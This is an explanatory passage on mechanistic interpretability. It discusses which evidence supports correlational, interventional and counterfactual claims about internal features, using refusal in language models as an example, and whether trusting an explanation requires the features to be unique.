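Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its interpretation, and the distance between weights is an imperfect measure of whether it does. Very different weights can compute the same function. In the one-neuron network y = a · max(0, wx), for example, multiplying a by a positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A small change in the weights can also change the function a lot. With a = 600, changing w from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses which inputs the neuron responds to. Limiting the change in the function itself would protect the interpretation more directly.

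### Which evidence supports which claim

People who explain networks often use similar words for claims of different strengths. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

| Claim about an internal feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature predicts refusal | A correlation across many prompts |
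| Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses | An experiment that changes it across many prompts |
| Changing the feature would have made the model refuse this particular prompt | A comparison for the same prompt, with a clear account of what stays fixed |

Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in the row below it. For example, a feature may predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both, in which case changing the feature does not affect refusal.

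Joshi and colleagues regard claims of the last kind as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a network without randomness, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with one feature changed. It is still difficult to decide which other quantities to hold fixed, and whether the network could ever reach the altered state by itself.

Before calling a feature *the* refusal mechanism, researchers also have to show that it is unique. An experiment may prove that changing the feature causes refusal, but changing another feature might cause it too, just as there are alternative circuits for XOR. Uniqueness also has to be shown for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which can differ between training runs.

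In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a strong causal claim, although many researchers may mean only that a feature predicts something. The study is therefore better evidence that the claims are worded ambiguously than that the findings are false.

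### Whether trust requires uniqueness

A more modest thesis is that uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation. It isn't sufficient because a reader may still misunderstand unique features, such as p and q in the rectangle machine. Whether it is necessary is less clear.

Joshi and colleagues argue that methods without identification guarantees often work in one setting and fail in another. Edits to a model's factual knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and detectors trained on a model's features can fail on new kinds of text. With an identification theorem, users would know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it is false. Barez and colleagues describe a related call in recent work for interpretability claims that other researchers can reproduce and could prove wrong.

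Méloux and colleagues consider the opposite view, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues reply that an explanation's success on one task justifies confidence in it on other tasks only if that success rules out explanations that would also succeed on the first task but fail on the others.

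That reply supports a narrower requirement than a unique explanation, which is that the remaining explanations agree on the user's question. Xi and Bloem-Reddy require the same of an identifiable task. A user can therefore trust either the network that uses w and h or the one that uses p and q to show how widening a rectangle affects its perimeter, but not to show how much the width contributed.

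Joshi and colleagues suggest a similar rule for language models. For a yes-or-no classification, it may be enough to identify the features up to a linear map, because a weighted sum of them can still separate the classes. Steering may require only that related concepts stay together in a block, while editing one piece of knowledge may require identifying individual features. These are proposals, and Joshi and colleagues list the weakest guarantee each task needs as an open question.

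It also matters whether a claim is about one network or something beyond it. The statement "this network computes the perimeter as 2.8p + 0.4q" is true of that network even if every other training run finds different features. An auditor who wants to know how a particular model reached a decision can therefore rely on features built into its computation, if the auditor understands them. But a biologist who trains a network on cell images and concludes that the cells vary in two specific ways is making a claim about cells. If another run fits the images equally well with different features, the biologist has no grounds for preferring the first pair.
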